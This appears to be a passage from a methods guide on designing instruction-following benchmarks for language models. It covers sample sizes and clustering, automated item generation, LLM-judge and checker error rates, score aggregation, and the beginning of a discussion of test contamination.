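Such values also occur in real data. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The intraclass correlation was 0.258 and the design effect 5.90, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors with and without adjusting for clustering. The adjusted errors were 3.05 times as large on DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, which has a few per passage.

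The closest parallel to a test built from constraint templates is *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment. It has 5,180 questions generated from 118 rules written by experts. A model's accuracy varied between rules with an average standard deviation of 0.222, close to the 0.20 in the invented example. Confidence intervals that treated the rule as the unit were 3.2 times as wide as the usual ones. De Silva and colleagues put the effective sample at about 130 questions, but intervals of that width imply about 500 (5,180 divided by 3.2²), which is still only about a tenth of the questions generated.

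### Repeated runs and prompt wording

Averaging several runs of each prompt reduces the error from a model's inconsistency, but the extra runs aren't new items. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, has 225 short scenarios and 6,750 runs per model. By its calculation, treating the runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

Repeated runs also do not reduce the differences between types. If half of the 0.12 in the invented test comes from inconsistency between runs, running each prompt five times lowers the standard error for 25 types only from 4.3 to 4.2 points. Some testers instead lower the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test and can turn noise between runs into larger differences between questions, which more runs cannot remove.

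Wording is another source of error. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) made slightly altered versions of IFEval's prompts and found that models often passed one version and failed another. If each prompt has its own wording, these effects average out as the test grows. But if a builder writes five versions of each prompt, each group of five forms another cluster. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates its error by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases.

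Error from wording that every item shares, such as the system prompt or the instructions to a judge, doesn't average out across items. In simulations of tests with this kind of error, Messing found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less and less often as items were added, because the intervals shrank while the shared error stayed the same. The only remedy is to run the test with several versions of the shared wording. The effect may be small, but a builder needs to run a pilot to find out. On MMLU, average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings.

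### Planning a comparison of two models

Most readers want to know which of two models is better. Both models should take the same prompts, so that the builder can make a paired comparison using the difference on each prompt: 1 if only the first model passes, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if they agree. A prompt that is hard for both models lowers both scores but doesn't change the difference between them.

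By convention, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference it was built to find, and a 5% chance of reporting one when the models are equal. Miller and Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, give equivalent formulas for the number of independent prompts:

prompts needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences / (difference to detect)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Models A and B from the earlier invented example disagreed on 125 of 500 prompts, which makes the variance about 0.25. To detect a difference of three points, the builder needs 7.84 × 0.25/0.03², or about 2,180 prompts. With 500 prompts, the test can reliably detect only differences of at least 6.3 points.

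If each model took its own random set, the builder would need about 2,940 prompts per model. Pairing saves more when the models pass and fail the same prompts. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one. Miller's example needs only 969 questions to detect a three-point difference because it assumes a variance of 1/9 and no inconsistency between runs.

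Averaging several runs helps more when comparing two models on the same questions than when scoring one model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in these paired comparisons, inconsistency between runs usually causes more error than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models have to differ by 11 points to be distinguishable in an unpaired test. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

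Constraint types still matter when comparing two models, but less than they do for a single score. *Who Gets Named* points out that when every model answers the same prompts, a design effect for separate groups would be the wrong correction, because what the prompts have in common cancels out. But one model may still be better at word limits and the other at tone. Suppose A's lead over B varies between types with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then 0.01 of the variance of 0.25 is between types and 0.24 is within them. With 25 types and 20 prompts each, the design effect is 1.76 and the smallest detectable difference is 8.3 points. With so few types, the normal distribution makes this figure slightly too low. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses the t distribution instead, which would raise it to 8.7 points.

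The builder can solve the same formula for the number of types:

types needed = 7.84 × (0.01 + 0.24/m) / (difference to detect)²

| Difference to detect | Prompts per type | Runs per prompt | Types needed | Prompts in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 20 | 1 | 192 | 3,840 |
| 3 points | 20 | 4 | 140 | 2,800 |
| 5 points | 20 | 1 | about 70 | about 1,400 |

The second row assumes that two-thirds of the 0.24 is inconsistency between runs, so four runs reduce the total to 0.12. Detecting a three-point difference requires at least 88 constraint types, however many prompts each type has. Under these assumptions, IFEval's 25 types are too few to reliably detect such a difference in constraint following in general.

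Real leaderboards have the same difficulty. Kotawala found that even with 12,032 questions, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) is too small to reliably detect four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten. Treating the 14 subjects as clusters raised the number to six, but that adjustment is right only for generalizing to other subjects.

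## Writing and generating new items

The expert panel found that the invented 500-prompt test had no items that ask the assistant to change one part of a text and leave the rest unchanged, so the builder has to write some. A test that compares models closely also needs many constraint types, with several prompts for each. Writing them all by hand is slow. Educational testers need fresh questions for every exam, and since the 1960s they have looked for ways to generate items from rules.

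### Item forms and item models

An item form is a list of rules for producing a set of related questions. *A "Universe-Defined" System of Arithmetic Achievement Tests* (Hively, Patterson and Page, 1968) applied the idea to arithmetic. A simple item form might read, "Subtract a two-digit number from a three-digit number whose last digit is the smaller of the two", so that the pupil has to borrow. There are 45 suitable pairs of last digits and 810 choices for the other digits, which makes 36,450 problems.

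In the same year, the psychologist H. G. Osburn explained that if such rules specify every item that could appear, and a tester draws each test at random from those items, the score generalizes to the whole set by ordinary sampling theory. This answers Loevinger's objection that items have no population, but only for the population that the rules define. Wells Hively's later work dealt with that limit by separating reliability from validity, according to *Investigating Alternative Approaches for Analyzing Item/Task Model Data* (Olsen, Olsen and Smith, 2010). Reliability was the accuracy of the estimated success rate within the specified set, and validity was the generalization from that set to the wider body of knowledge. For example, a thousand subtraction problems give a very reliable estimate of how well a pupil subtracts, but they can't show that the pupil knows how to divide.

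Testers now usually call such a pattern an item model. Gierl and Lai (2025), in *Module 34 Automated Item Generation*, compare it to a mould. Specialists write the model and mark the features that can change. They then collect and organise the content for each feature, and a program combines the pieces into hundreds or thousands of items. The method is still in use, for example for the picture-based mathematics questions in *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory Grounded Automatic Item Generation* (2025).

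In *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering*, Gierl, Zhou and Alves distinguish radicals, the deep features that alter an item's difficulty, from incidentals, the surface features that don't. Items that differ only in their incidentals are isomorphs, and items that also differ in a radical are variants.

A tester can't always tell an incidental from a radical by looking. Olsen and colleagues describe a trial for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US school survey, in which researchers generated isomorphs for 15 of the 26 questions in an eighth-grade mathematics test. They gave each of three forms of the test to more than 900 pupils. The other 11 questions were identical across forms and served as a baseline. If the isomorphs vary in difficulty between forms no more than the identical questions do, the changed features are probably incidental.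 If they vary more, a statistical model that treats the isomorphs as equally hard will make pupils' scores look more precise than they are.

### An item model for a limit on sentences

An item model for the constraint type "at most N sentences" has three slots: the task, the number N and the wording of the limit. It also needs a scoring rule, here a checker that counts the sentences in the response and compares the count with N. With 40 tasks, 10 values of N and 5 wordings, a program can produce 2,000 prompts.

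N is a radical, but its effect depends on the task, because an upper limit matters only if the model would otherwise exceed it. In IFEval, a 487-word limit on a question about an ice rink was almost impossible to exceed. A builder can avoid such items by running each task several times without a limit, recording the usual length, and setting N to a fraction of that length. The lengths in this table are invented.

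| Generated prompt | Usual length | Limit as a share of usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Write a note telling my tenants that the water will be off on Thursday. Use at most 9 sentences. | 6 sentences | 150% |
| Write a note telling my tenants that the water will be off on Thursday. Use at most 3 sentences. | 6 sentences | 50% |
| Tell the parents in my class that Monday's trip has moved to Friday. No more than 3 sentences, please. | 6 sentences | 50% |
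| Explain how a heat pump works in 8 sentences or fewer. | 16 sentences | 50% |
| Explain how a heat pump works in 2 sentences or fewer. | 16 sentences | 12.5% |

Almost any sensible note passes a nine-sentence limit. The three-sentence note to tenants and the message to parents are probably isomorphs, since they differ only in topic and wording. The eight-sentence explanation has the same 50% limit but may be harder, because a note can be shortened by cutting greetings and apologies, whereas a shorter explanation has to leave out some of the facts.

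Even an item's topic can turn out to be a radical, a feature that affects difficulty. A checker that counts sentences by counting full stops would count four in "Dr. Patel arrives at 9 a.m. on Tuesday." Tasks about medical appointments would then be harder than tasks about school trips, for a reason unrelated to following instructions.

### Six ways for an item to be new

The smallest change that makes an item new is replacing its values, and each larger change supports a different claim about what a model has learned.

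| What is new | What the model already knows | Example of a new item | What success suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | "At most 100 words" | "At most 65 words" | It can apply the constraint type at other values |
| Wording | "At most 100 words" | "A hundred words, tops" | It understands the requirement as well as the usual phrase |
| Pairing of task and constraint | Word limits on essays | A word limit on a recipe | The skill carries over to other tasks |
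| Combination of constraints | Word limits and fixed closing phrases, separately | A 40-word limit with a 15-word closing phrase | It can meet familiar constraints together |
| Constraint type | Limits on words and sentences | "End every sentence with an emoji" | It can meet unfamiliar constraints on a response |
| Kind of instruction | Constraints on a single response | "From now on, whenever I paste a list, sort it and say nothing else" | It can follow instructions of unfamiliar kinds |

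Each claim needs several examples. A model that passes one unfamiliar constraint type may fail the next ten.

New values can make a test harder than expected. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on values outside the test's range, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20. It scored consistently lower on IFEval than a model trained on the test's own range. Besides the unfamiliar numbers, the cause may also be that a limit of 30 sentences rarely forces a model to cut anything, so the training gave it little practice at being brief.

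Deciding whether a constraint type is new also takes judgement. Pyatkin and colleagues released IFTrain, a set of 29 constraint types for training, along with IFBench. They describe these types as separate from those in the test, but both sets include an instruction to put a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. IFTrain also asks for a palindrome, and IFBench asks for ten palindromes of at least five characters. Passing these items shows only that a model trained on IFTrain can handle new values of constraint types it has already seen.

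A builder seldom knows what a commercial model was trained on, so they can usually say only that a constraint type doesn't appear in the public tests and training sets.

A model may fail a new type of constraint because it is unfamiliar or because it is hard. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately looked for challenging constraints, and even a careful person would struggle to write a paragraph in which every word has a prime number of letters. Part of the gap between a model's scores on IFEval and IFBench must therefore come from difficulty. A builder can separate the two causes by including some new types that are easy, such as "put a star before every name", because a model that fails those has trouble with unfamiliar constraints.

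### How LIFT-Bench generates an item

Goldstein and colleagues automated nearly the whole process for LIFT-Bench, a test of document drafting that they released in October 2026. Most of its prompts attach constraints to individual sections of the document. One of their published examples is about the Ice Hockey World Championships.

The topics come from a list of about 40,000 important Wikipedia articles. The program removes duplicates, keeps the first 4,000 titles, and splits them into 100 for the test and 3,900 for a companion training set, so no topic appears in both. Drawing titles at random would be safer, because if the list is in any meaningful order, the first 4,000 will overrepresent some subjects.

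The program then creates a random skeleton of headings, with about four sections to write in a short document and nine in a long one. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, fills in headings that suit the topic, such as "History and Significance" for the hockey document. If the model adds or drops a heading, the program discards the outline.

Next, a separate generator for each constraint type proposes candidates for every section. Some generators choose from fixed options, such as ten languages or three styles of capitalisation. Others ask Qwen for keywords or for points the section must cover. For each section it selects, the program samples from these candidates one to four constraints for checkers and one to four for a judge. The hockey document's section on history must discuss the event's importance, trace its origins, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and be written in German.

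Finally, a template turns everything into a prompt that lists each section's constraints in bullets. A "flat" version has no outline and applies its constraints to the whole response, as IFEval does. Goldstein and colleagues also tried having a language model rewrite the prompts' openings to sound more natural. The model sometimes followed the constraints itself and returned a request in capital letters, or in German with emoji, so the released prompts keep the template's wording.

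A topic drops out if any step fails. Of the 100 test topics, 10 failed for flat prompts, 15 for short documents and 34 for long ones. The long documents may therefore over-represent topics that Qwen handles well.

The test has 784 tasks but at most 100 topics, because the program reuses each topic and outline with different numbers of constraints. This limits variety, but it lets Goldstein and colleagues change one radical, the number of constraints, while the document stays the same. On short documents, the score of GPT-5 nano, a small model, fell from 0.71 with the fewest constraints to 0.47 with the most. The score of GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. So a feature can be a strong radical for one model and close to incidental for another.

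### Business templates and expert writers

In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) built each prompt for their test, MOSAIC, by combining one of four writing tasks (such as a marketing email or a staff memo) with one of eight products and between one and 20 constraints from a list of 21. They generated every possible order for sets of up to three constraints and shuffled larger sets several times. This produced 765,472 prompts. They kept 4,000, chosen so that each constraint appears about equally often in lists of every length and, as far as possible, at every position.

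This balance makes MOSAIC useful for diagnosis. Purpura and colleagues found that the order of constraints affects how well models follow them. Llama and Qwen models were better at following constraints near the start of the list, while Claude and Gemini did better with later ones.

Many of MOSAIC's constraints, such as short paragraphs, approved keywords and no unsupported superlatives, would fit in a company's style guide. The combinations are less realistic, because MOSAIC chooses them at random. The 4,000 prompts are also less varied than they might seem. A prompt with 20 constraints leaves out only one of the 21, so the longest prompts all contain nearly the same constraints.

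Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) had experts write every prompt for *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*. Each expert drafts a request and a reference response, then writes 10 to 40 scoring criteria. A second expert reviews the item, and a senior reviewer settles any disagreement. The tasks resemble professional work, such as fitting appointments into a schedule or editing a document in several rounds. Some constraints apply only under certain conditions, and others go unstated because a competent colleague would infer them.

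| | LIFT-Bench | MOSAIC | ComplexConstraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 784 tasks | 4,000 prompts | 75 public prompts |
| Cost of another item | Some computing time | Almost nothing | Several experts' time |
| Variety | Many topics, one kind of task, nine constraint types | 32 pairs of task and product, 21 constraints | Several kinds of professional task, with new criteria for each prompt |
| Naturalness | Template wording and some odd combinations | Realistic constraints in arbitrary combinations | Closest to real requests |

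Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that expert writing costs more, though they give no figures. They work for Surge AI, which sells this kind of expertise, so they have an interest in showing that it is worth the cost. They say the prompts' difficulty "arises naturally" from realistic work, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that writers can try a draft on leading models and revise it to reach a suitable difficulty. Prompts revised this way are likely to be harder than a random sample of requests at work, so it would be wrong to infer from the best score in June 2026 (40.4%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro) that models fail most professional requests.

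### Contradictory and impossible items

When a program combines constraints at random, some of them will conflict. For their training prompts, Pyatkin and colleagues kept a dictionary of constraint types that don't go together. For IFBench, annotators also read every prompt to confirm that its constraint suited the task.

A dictionary of conflicting pairs misses conflicts between three or more constraints. Suppose a prompt asks for at most two sentences, at most ten words per sentence, and 25 different keywords. A response can meet any two of these constraints but not all three, because two sentences of ten words have room for only 20 keywords. Conflicts can also depend on the constraints' values, so the builder's program needs simple arithmetic as well as a list of forbidden pairs.

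LIFT-Bench doesn't check a task's constraints against one another, so each generator has to avoid clashes in advance, for example by proposing no more than one language per section. Odd combinations still get through. In the hockey example, the section has to be in German and use the English word "tournament" three times, although the German word is "Turnier". A model can do both, but few users would ask for it. MOSAIC has a similar problem when it requires both a marker at the start of the content and a response in JSON. When Qwen3 8B met one of these constraints, it tended to fail the other, with a correlation of −0.53.

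The best proof that an item can be satisfied is a response that passes. Mehta and colleagues' experts write a reference response for every prompt, but that is impractical for thousands of generated items. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, describes an automatic filter that drops any training prompt that a strong model fails in all four attempts, and any that the model in training already passes more than 80% of the time.

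That is sensible for training but too strict for a test. Like *ComplexIF*'s filter, it removes items that are hard but possible, since a model that passes an item 30% of the time has a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of failing four times in a row. Having a person try the items that the model fails would be better.

### Pilot testing and the habits of one generator

Piloting the draft test on several models reveals faults that a reader might miss. When weak models do better than strong ones on an item, something is often wrong with it. For instance, an item might ask for no more than five bullet points. If the strong models add a helpful introductory line and the checker counts it as a sixth point, only the weak models pass. The builder should then correct the checker and keep the item.

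All seven models that Purpura and colleagues tested met eight of MOSAIC's 21 constraints, including positive language and short sentences, at least 97% of the time. Constraints this easy don't help rank models, but the builder should keep them if users often ask for them.

Reading items one by one or piloting them won't show that they are all alike. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the headings, content requirements and keywords for all of LIFT-Bench. In the hockey example, both content requirements for the history section begin with "The text should", where a user might just have asked how the championships started. More topics won't add much variety if the same model writes the same sort of question about each one. The items might also be easier for closely related models, which were trained on similar text. Mehta and colleagues cite research on scoring criteria which found that adding more model-written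 criteria brought diminishing returns, while adding human-written ones kept bringing improvements.

A builder can have several models write prompts, each starting from different human examples. To check the results, the builder can mix the generated prompts with real requests and ask people to pick out the generated ones. If they nearly always succeed, the clues they mention show what to fix.

### Unfamiliar constraints that people might still want

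Novelty and representativeness still conflict even when the items have no faults. Developers already train on word limits and bullet points, so these make less novel tests. IFBench uses more unusual constraints, such as nesting brackets five levels deep or alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables, but few users would want these.

In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deliberately wrote unconventional instructions by listing habits that models learn in training, such as answering correctly and formatting text for easy reading, and reversing them. The eight resulting types include requests for deliberately wrong answers, text with intentional flaws and code without comments. Experts wrote the first questions, and reviewers from several professions had to approve each one unanimously. Several language models then generated 20 candidates for each combination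 of subject and type, and these candidates went through automatic filters and expert review. The final set has 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, but only about 506 are distinct because the two halves are translations of each other.

GPT-4.1 scored 83% on the English questions about code without comments, but only 31% on those that asked for deliberately wrong answers. The low score may reflect its training rather than a misunderstanding, since developers train models to be accurate and some may prefer a model that avoids giving false answers.

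Zhang and colleagues don't claim their instructions are useful in practice. They compare the instructions to IQ test puzzles, which can measure intelligence even though nobody meets them in daily life. The comparison sets a high standard, since psychologists have spent decades studying how IQ scores relate to results at school and work. A builder who uses reversed instructions would need to show that scores on them predict how well models handle users' own unusual requests. Some of the other instruction types need less defence because they are already ordinary requests. For example, programmers ask for code without comments, and people change their minds halfway through a conversation.

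A more cautious option is to keep the common constraint types, in the blueprint's proportions, and change only their values, wording and tasks. The test stays representative, but a model could still score higher because it was trained on those types. New combinations of constraints are harder for the model, especially when the constraints interact, as in "at most 80 words, not counting the address".

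For a company with its own log, rare requests are a better source. "Use the 24-hour clock everywhere except in the title" might appear once a year. It is a real request, and a developer is unlikely to have trained on that constraint. The drawback is that someone has to read thousands of ordinary requests to find a few dozen like it.

The builder should score items added for novelty separately. Suppose the builder of the invented test adds 100 prompts with rare constraint types to the 500 that follow the blueprint, and a model passes 400 of the 500 and 50 of the 100. The combined score of 75% doesn't estimate the pass rate users would experience, because fewer than a sixth of their requests have rare constraints. The builder should instead report 80% for the app's usual requests and 50% for the rare ones.

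## Scoring responses without narrowing the test

Every new item needs a rule for scoring the response, and that rule limits which requests the test can include. If the builder of the invented 500-prompt test keeps only what a program can check, the test loses most requirements about tone, relevance and content. In the weighting example, a test of format and length alone covered only 55% of the task universe. The loss is greater when requests combine constraints. If a program can check half of all constraints, and each request has three independent ones, the program can fully check only one request in eight. The builder has to leave out the other seven or score only part of what those users asked for.

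### Three ways to score the same response

Suppose the landlord asks for a friendly note of at most 100 words, and the assistant writes, "Hi everyone! Just a quick heads-up that the water will be off on Thursday from 9 to 5. Sorry for the trouble, and thanks for your patience!" A checker counts the words and passes the note.

A checklist breaks the request into yes/no questions for a judge. Does the note tell the tenants that the water will be off on Thursday? Is it friendly? Does it keep to 100 words? The answer to all three is yes, so the note passes again.

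An expert rubric can also include criteria that the user didn't state. A property manager might add "gives no details that the user didn't supply". The note then fails because it gives hours that the landlord never mentioned, and a tenant who plans to shower at six may find the water still off.

A second response, "Hello, lovely neighbours! Wishing you all a wonderful, sunny week", meets both constraints and ignores the request.

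| Scoring method | Note with invented hours | Greeting that ignores the request |
|---|---|---|
| Checker for the word limit | Pass | Pass |
| Yes/no checklist, including the task | Pass | Fail |
| Expert rubric | Fail | Fail |

Two tests from 2024 helped to establish checklists as a way to score responses. As Goldstein and colleagues summarise them, InFoBench splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no requirements, and ComplexBench scores responses with yes/no questions, answering some with program rules and others with GPT-4.

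### How experts write rubrics

For *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 1,645 prompts, about three-quarters of which come at the end of longer conversations. Each prompt's writer also wrote up to 20 criteria for the final response, and other people reviewed them. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, answers a yes/no question for each criterion, and a response passes only if every answer is yes. GPT-5 had the highest average in 2025, at 77.9%. The experts kept only prompts that a model had failed, so scores should be lower than in ordinary conversations.

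One rubric published by He and colleagues is for a list of hikes in the Ozarks. Its seven questions include whether the response recommends five to eight hikes, puts the shortest first and replaces two trails from the previous turn. None is about whether the trails exist, so a list of imaginary ones could pass. They deliberately avoided prompts that also test factual accuracy. This keeps the score focused on instructions, but it leaves out a requirement most hikers would consider too obvious to state.

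ComplexConstraints includes such unstated requirements among the 1,559 criteria for its public prompts. Before writing criteria, the experts read several model responses and restate what the user wants and why. Mehta and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary.

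The experts then test each criterion on the judge. They grade a reference response by hand and check that the judge gives the same verdict. They then edit the response so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. A criterion requiring a poem to "avoid alliteration" failed this test because the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration. The experts fixed it by defining alliteration as the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words. This procedure catches ambiguous wording, but it doesn't measure how often the judge will be wrong about responses from new models.

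### How often judges agree with people

A builder needs a larger set of human labels for that. Goldstein and colleagues had people label 305 responses to judged constraints in LIFT-Bench. The judge accepted 221 of the 227 responses that met their constraint, a sensitivity of 97%. It rejected only 33 of the 78 that didn't, a specificity of 42%.

The judge's F1 score of 0.73 is the average of its scores for two verdicts, 0.90 for "met" and 0.56 for "not met". Each score balances how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict against how many of the true cases it finds. The average alone doesn't show that the judge is far too lenient. The error rates on ordinary responses may differ somewhat, because Goldstein and colleagues chose the sample partly by an earlier judge's verdicts.

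Plain accuracy hides leniency even more. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 653 constraints and found accuracies between 77% and 86%. Since the responses met 85% of the constraints, a judge that always answered yes would have been about as accurate as the best one. The judges often accepted constraints that a response had only partly met. They were also inconsistent across five runs, with the steadiest judge changing its verdict at least once on 3% of constraints and the least steady on 35%.

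Other studies also found judges useful but unreliable. He et al. measured an F1 of 0.72 for o3-mini against human labels. Purpura et al. reported agreement scores of 0.82 and 0.83 between MOSAIC's judge, GPT-4o-mini, and two experts, compared with 0.94 between the experts themselves.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the cases. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,486 verdicts on single criteria, all of which had at first divided a group of judges. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, was 84% on the easier cases and 56% on the harder ones, where guessing would give 50%. o3 did best on the harder cases, at 85%, but it had helped to decide the correct answers. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) asked models which of two responses followed an instruction better. GPT-3.5 chose correctly in 82.5% of ordinary pairs but 36.4% of adversarial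 ones. A builder should therefore measure a judge's accuracy on responses to the test's own items instead of relying on a published figure.

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what the builder shows it. LIFT-Bench gives its judge one criterion and only the part of the document that criterion applies to. When Goldstein and colleagues gave the same judge the full request and the whole document, it accepted 292 of the 305 responses and its F1 fell to 0.54. Pan and colleagues also found that judges did better with one criterion at a time than with a whole checklist. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports the same pattern for agents' work, where checking criteria in batches saves effort but lowers accuracy. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts also helped, though each extra vote added less.

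### What judge errors do to a score

A judge's pass rate mixes correct passes with false ones. Let t be the true pass rate, s the judge's sensitivity and c its specificity. The judge passes a share s of the good responses and a share 1 − c of the bad ones, so:

observed pass rate = t × s + (1 − t) × (1 − c)

Collecting the terms in t gives t × (s + c − 1) + (1 − c). Subtracting 1 − c from the observed rate and dividing by s + c − 1 then gives the true rate:

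t = (observed pass rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 390 of the 500 responses in the invented test, or 78%. The corrected rate is (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 80%, which means the judge passed 360 of 400 good responses and 30 of 100 bad ones. Its errors nearly cancel here, but they wouldn't for a much weaker or stronger model. True rates of 50% and 95% would appear as 60% and 87%, so this judge makes models look more alike than they are.

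The correction makes the score less precise, because the builder has to estimate s and c from human labels. With estimates from 100 good and 100 bad responses, the standard error rises from 1.9 points for the raw score to about 5.3 for the corrected one, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 70% to 90%. About two-thirds of the corrected score's variance comes from the labels, so labelling more responses would help more than adding prompts.

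### Errors that differ between models

A judge with the same error rates for every model shrinks the gaps between their scores but keeps their order. With the rates above, the observed gap is 0.6 times the true one, so a five-point lead appears as three points.

If a judge's error rates differ between models, it can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose model A truly passes 80% of the prompts and model B 75%, but B writes more polished prose. The judge accepts 90% of the good responses from both models, but it also accepts 30% of A's bad responses and 60% of B's. A's observed score is then 78% and B's is 82.5%, so the weaker model leads by 4.5 points. Adding prompts would only make this wrong ranking look more certain. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on A raises A's score to 80% and B's to 87.5%, which widens B's false lead to 7.5 points.

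Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a real case in which a judge reversed the ranking of two models on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. A different correction, using separate human labels for each model, put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points. The judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers, and no correction fully fixed that. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and making a weaker claim when they differ between models. Judging biology answers isn't the same as judging tone or relevance, but the arithmetic applies to any yes/no verdict.

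### Errors in checkers

Checkers give the same verdict on the same response every time, so a mistake in one repeats on every run. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* lists several faults in IFEval. One prompt requires the character "#" at least four times, but the original checker could count only the letters a to z. Another requires the model to repeat a sentence that contains commas without using any commas, which is impossible.

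Text checkers tend to be too strict. For *CAPITU* (2026), an instruction-following test in Brazilian Portuguese, a person reviewed 100 cases without seeing the checkers' results. The reviewer agreed with all 53 passes but overturned eight of the 47 failures. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training rewards, reports the same problem in checkers for mathematics and science answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of these mistaken rejections came from differences in language, formatting or notation.

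Checkers for agents' work more often have the opposite problem of being too lenient. *Veritas* (2026) found that the checkers for 36 of 106 tasks in one coding benchmark gave full marks to a correct solution with one piece removed.

In a chat test that combines strict checkers with lenient judges, the scores may understate how well a model handles format and length and overstate how well it handles tone and content. Part of the difference between constraint types would then come from the scoring.

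Audits find such errors with little effort, but small audits can miss many of them. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) compared 19 checkers with human labels and found that one had counted a line of code formatting as a title. After a fix, 18 checkers matched the labels exactly, and the other wrongly failed three of 15 responses. But some of the comparisons used only 15 responses, and a checker that is wrong 18% of the time would still match all 15 labels about once in 20 tries. A builder can add edge cases to the audit, such as notes of 100 and 101 words, and valid responses in unusual formats.

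### Combining the verdicts

He and colleagues also show a response to the request for hikes in the Ozarks. It met six of the seven criteria, but its headings were bold without the required italics and underlining. The response fails under an all-or-nothing rule but scores 86% if the criteria are averaged.

All-or-nothing scoring suits a claim about how often users get everything they asked for, but with a long rubric, both the model's and the judge's errors accumulate. If a judge recognises 97% of met criteria, and its errors are independent, a perfect response to 20 criteria passes 54% of the time. Averaging the criteria would lower that response's expected score by three points. Some of the failures on tests with long rubrics, such as ComplexConstraints, may therefore be the judge's errors rather than the model's.

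A weighted score lets some criteria count more than others. Mehta and colleagues sort criteria into required, bonus and penalty groups. The score is the share of required criteria met, plus a multiple of the share of bonus criteria met, minus a multiple of the share of penalty criteria broken. In their instruction-following experiment, they treated every criterion as required, which turns the score into a plain average. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the weights help.

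The friendly greeting to the neighbours is a good test of any such rule. An evaluator can compare it with a friendly note that gives the news about the water but runs to 104 words.

| Rule | Greeting that ignores the request | Useful note of 104 words |
|---|---|---|
| All constraints, task not counted | Pass | Fail |
| Average of the two constraints | 100% | 50% |
| Average, with the task as a third criterion | 67% | 67% |
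| Weighted, with the task worth half | 50% | 75% |
| All or nothing, including the task | Fail | Fail |
| Average of the constraints, but zero if the task isn't done | 0% | 50% |

The first two rules score the useless response higher, and the third gives both responses the same score. Adding the task to an average is therefore not enough, especially when a prompt has many constraints.

LIFT-Bench has a milder form of this weakness. It gives 10% of the score to the document's outline and 90% to everything else. The 90% includes constraints that a program checks, such as keywords, emoji and language, and the generator draws these in about the same numbers as judged ones. By the published formula, a document of meaningless text that met all the program-checked constraints could score around 50%. Goldstein and colleagues say that a response with perfect formatting but no meaningful document scores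 close to zero, which is true of a document with only headings but not necessarily of one that meets these other constraints.

The invented test is meant to support the claim that the assistant meets every stated constraint. Its builder can pass a response only if it does the task and meets all the constraints. Each prompt then needs one more criterion, such as "tells the tenants that the water will be off on Thursday". The criterion should not require the note to be well written, because that would turn a test of following instructions into a test of writing.

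## Detecting contamination

Accurate scoring can't make up for a model having already seen the test items. Outsiders can rarely check for this directly, because most developers keep their training data secret. They usually have to infer exposure from the model's behaviour, and studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that such evidence is often misleading.

### Exact items, rephrased items and looked-up answers

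The simplest kind of contamination is an exact copy, as when a builder posts a test on a public website and a developer collects the prompts as training data. Training data can also contain rephrased items, which keep the task and the constraints but change the wording, as in "Let my tenants know there's no water on Thursday. Be nice about it, a hundred words tops." Developers can produce these by accident when they use a model to rewrite existing data. A model with web search or file access can also look up answers during the test, even if none of the test was in its training data.

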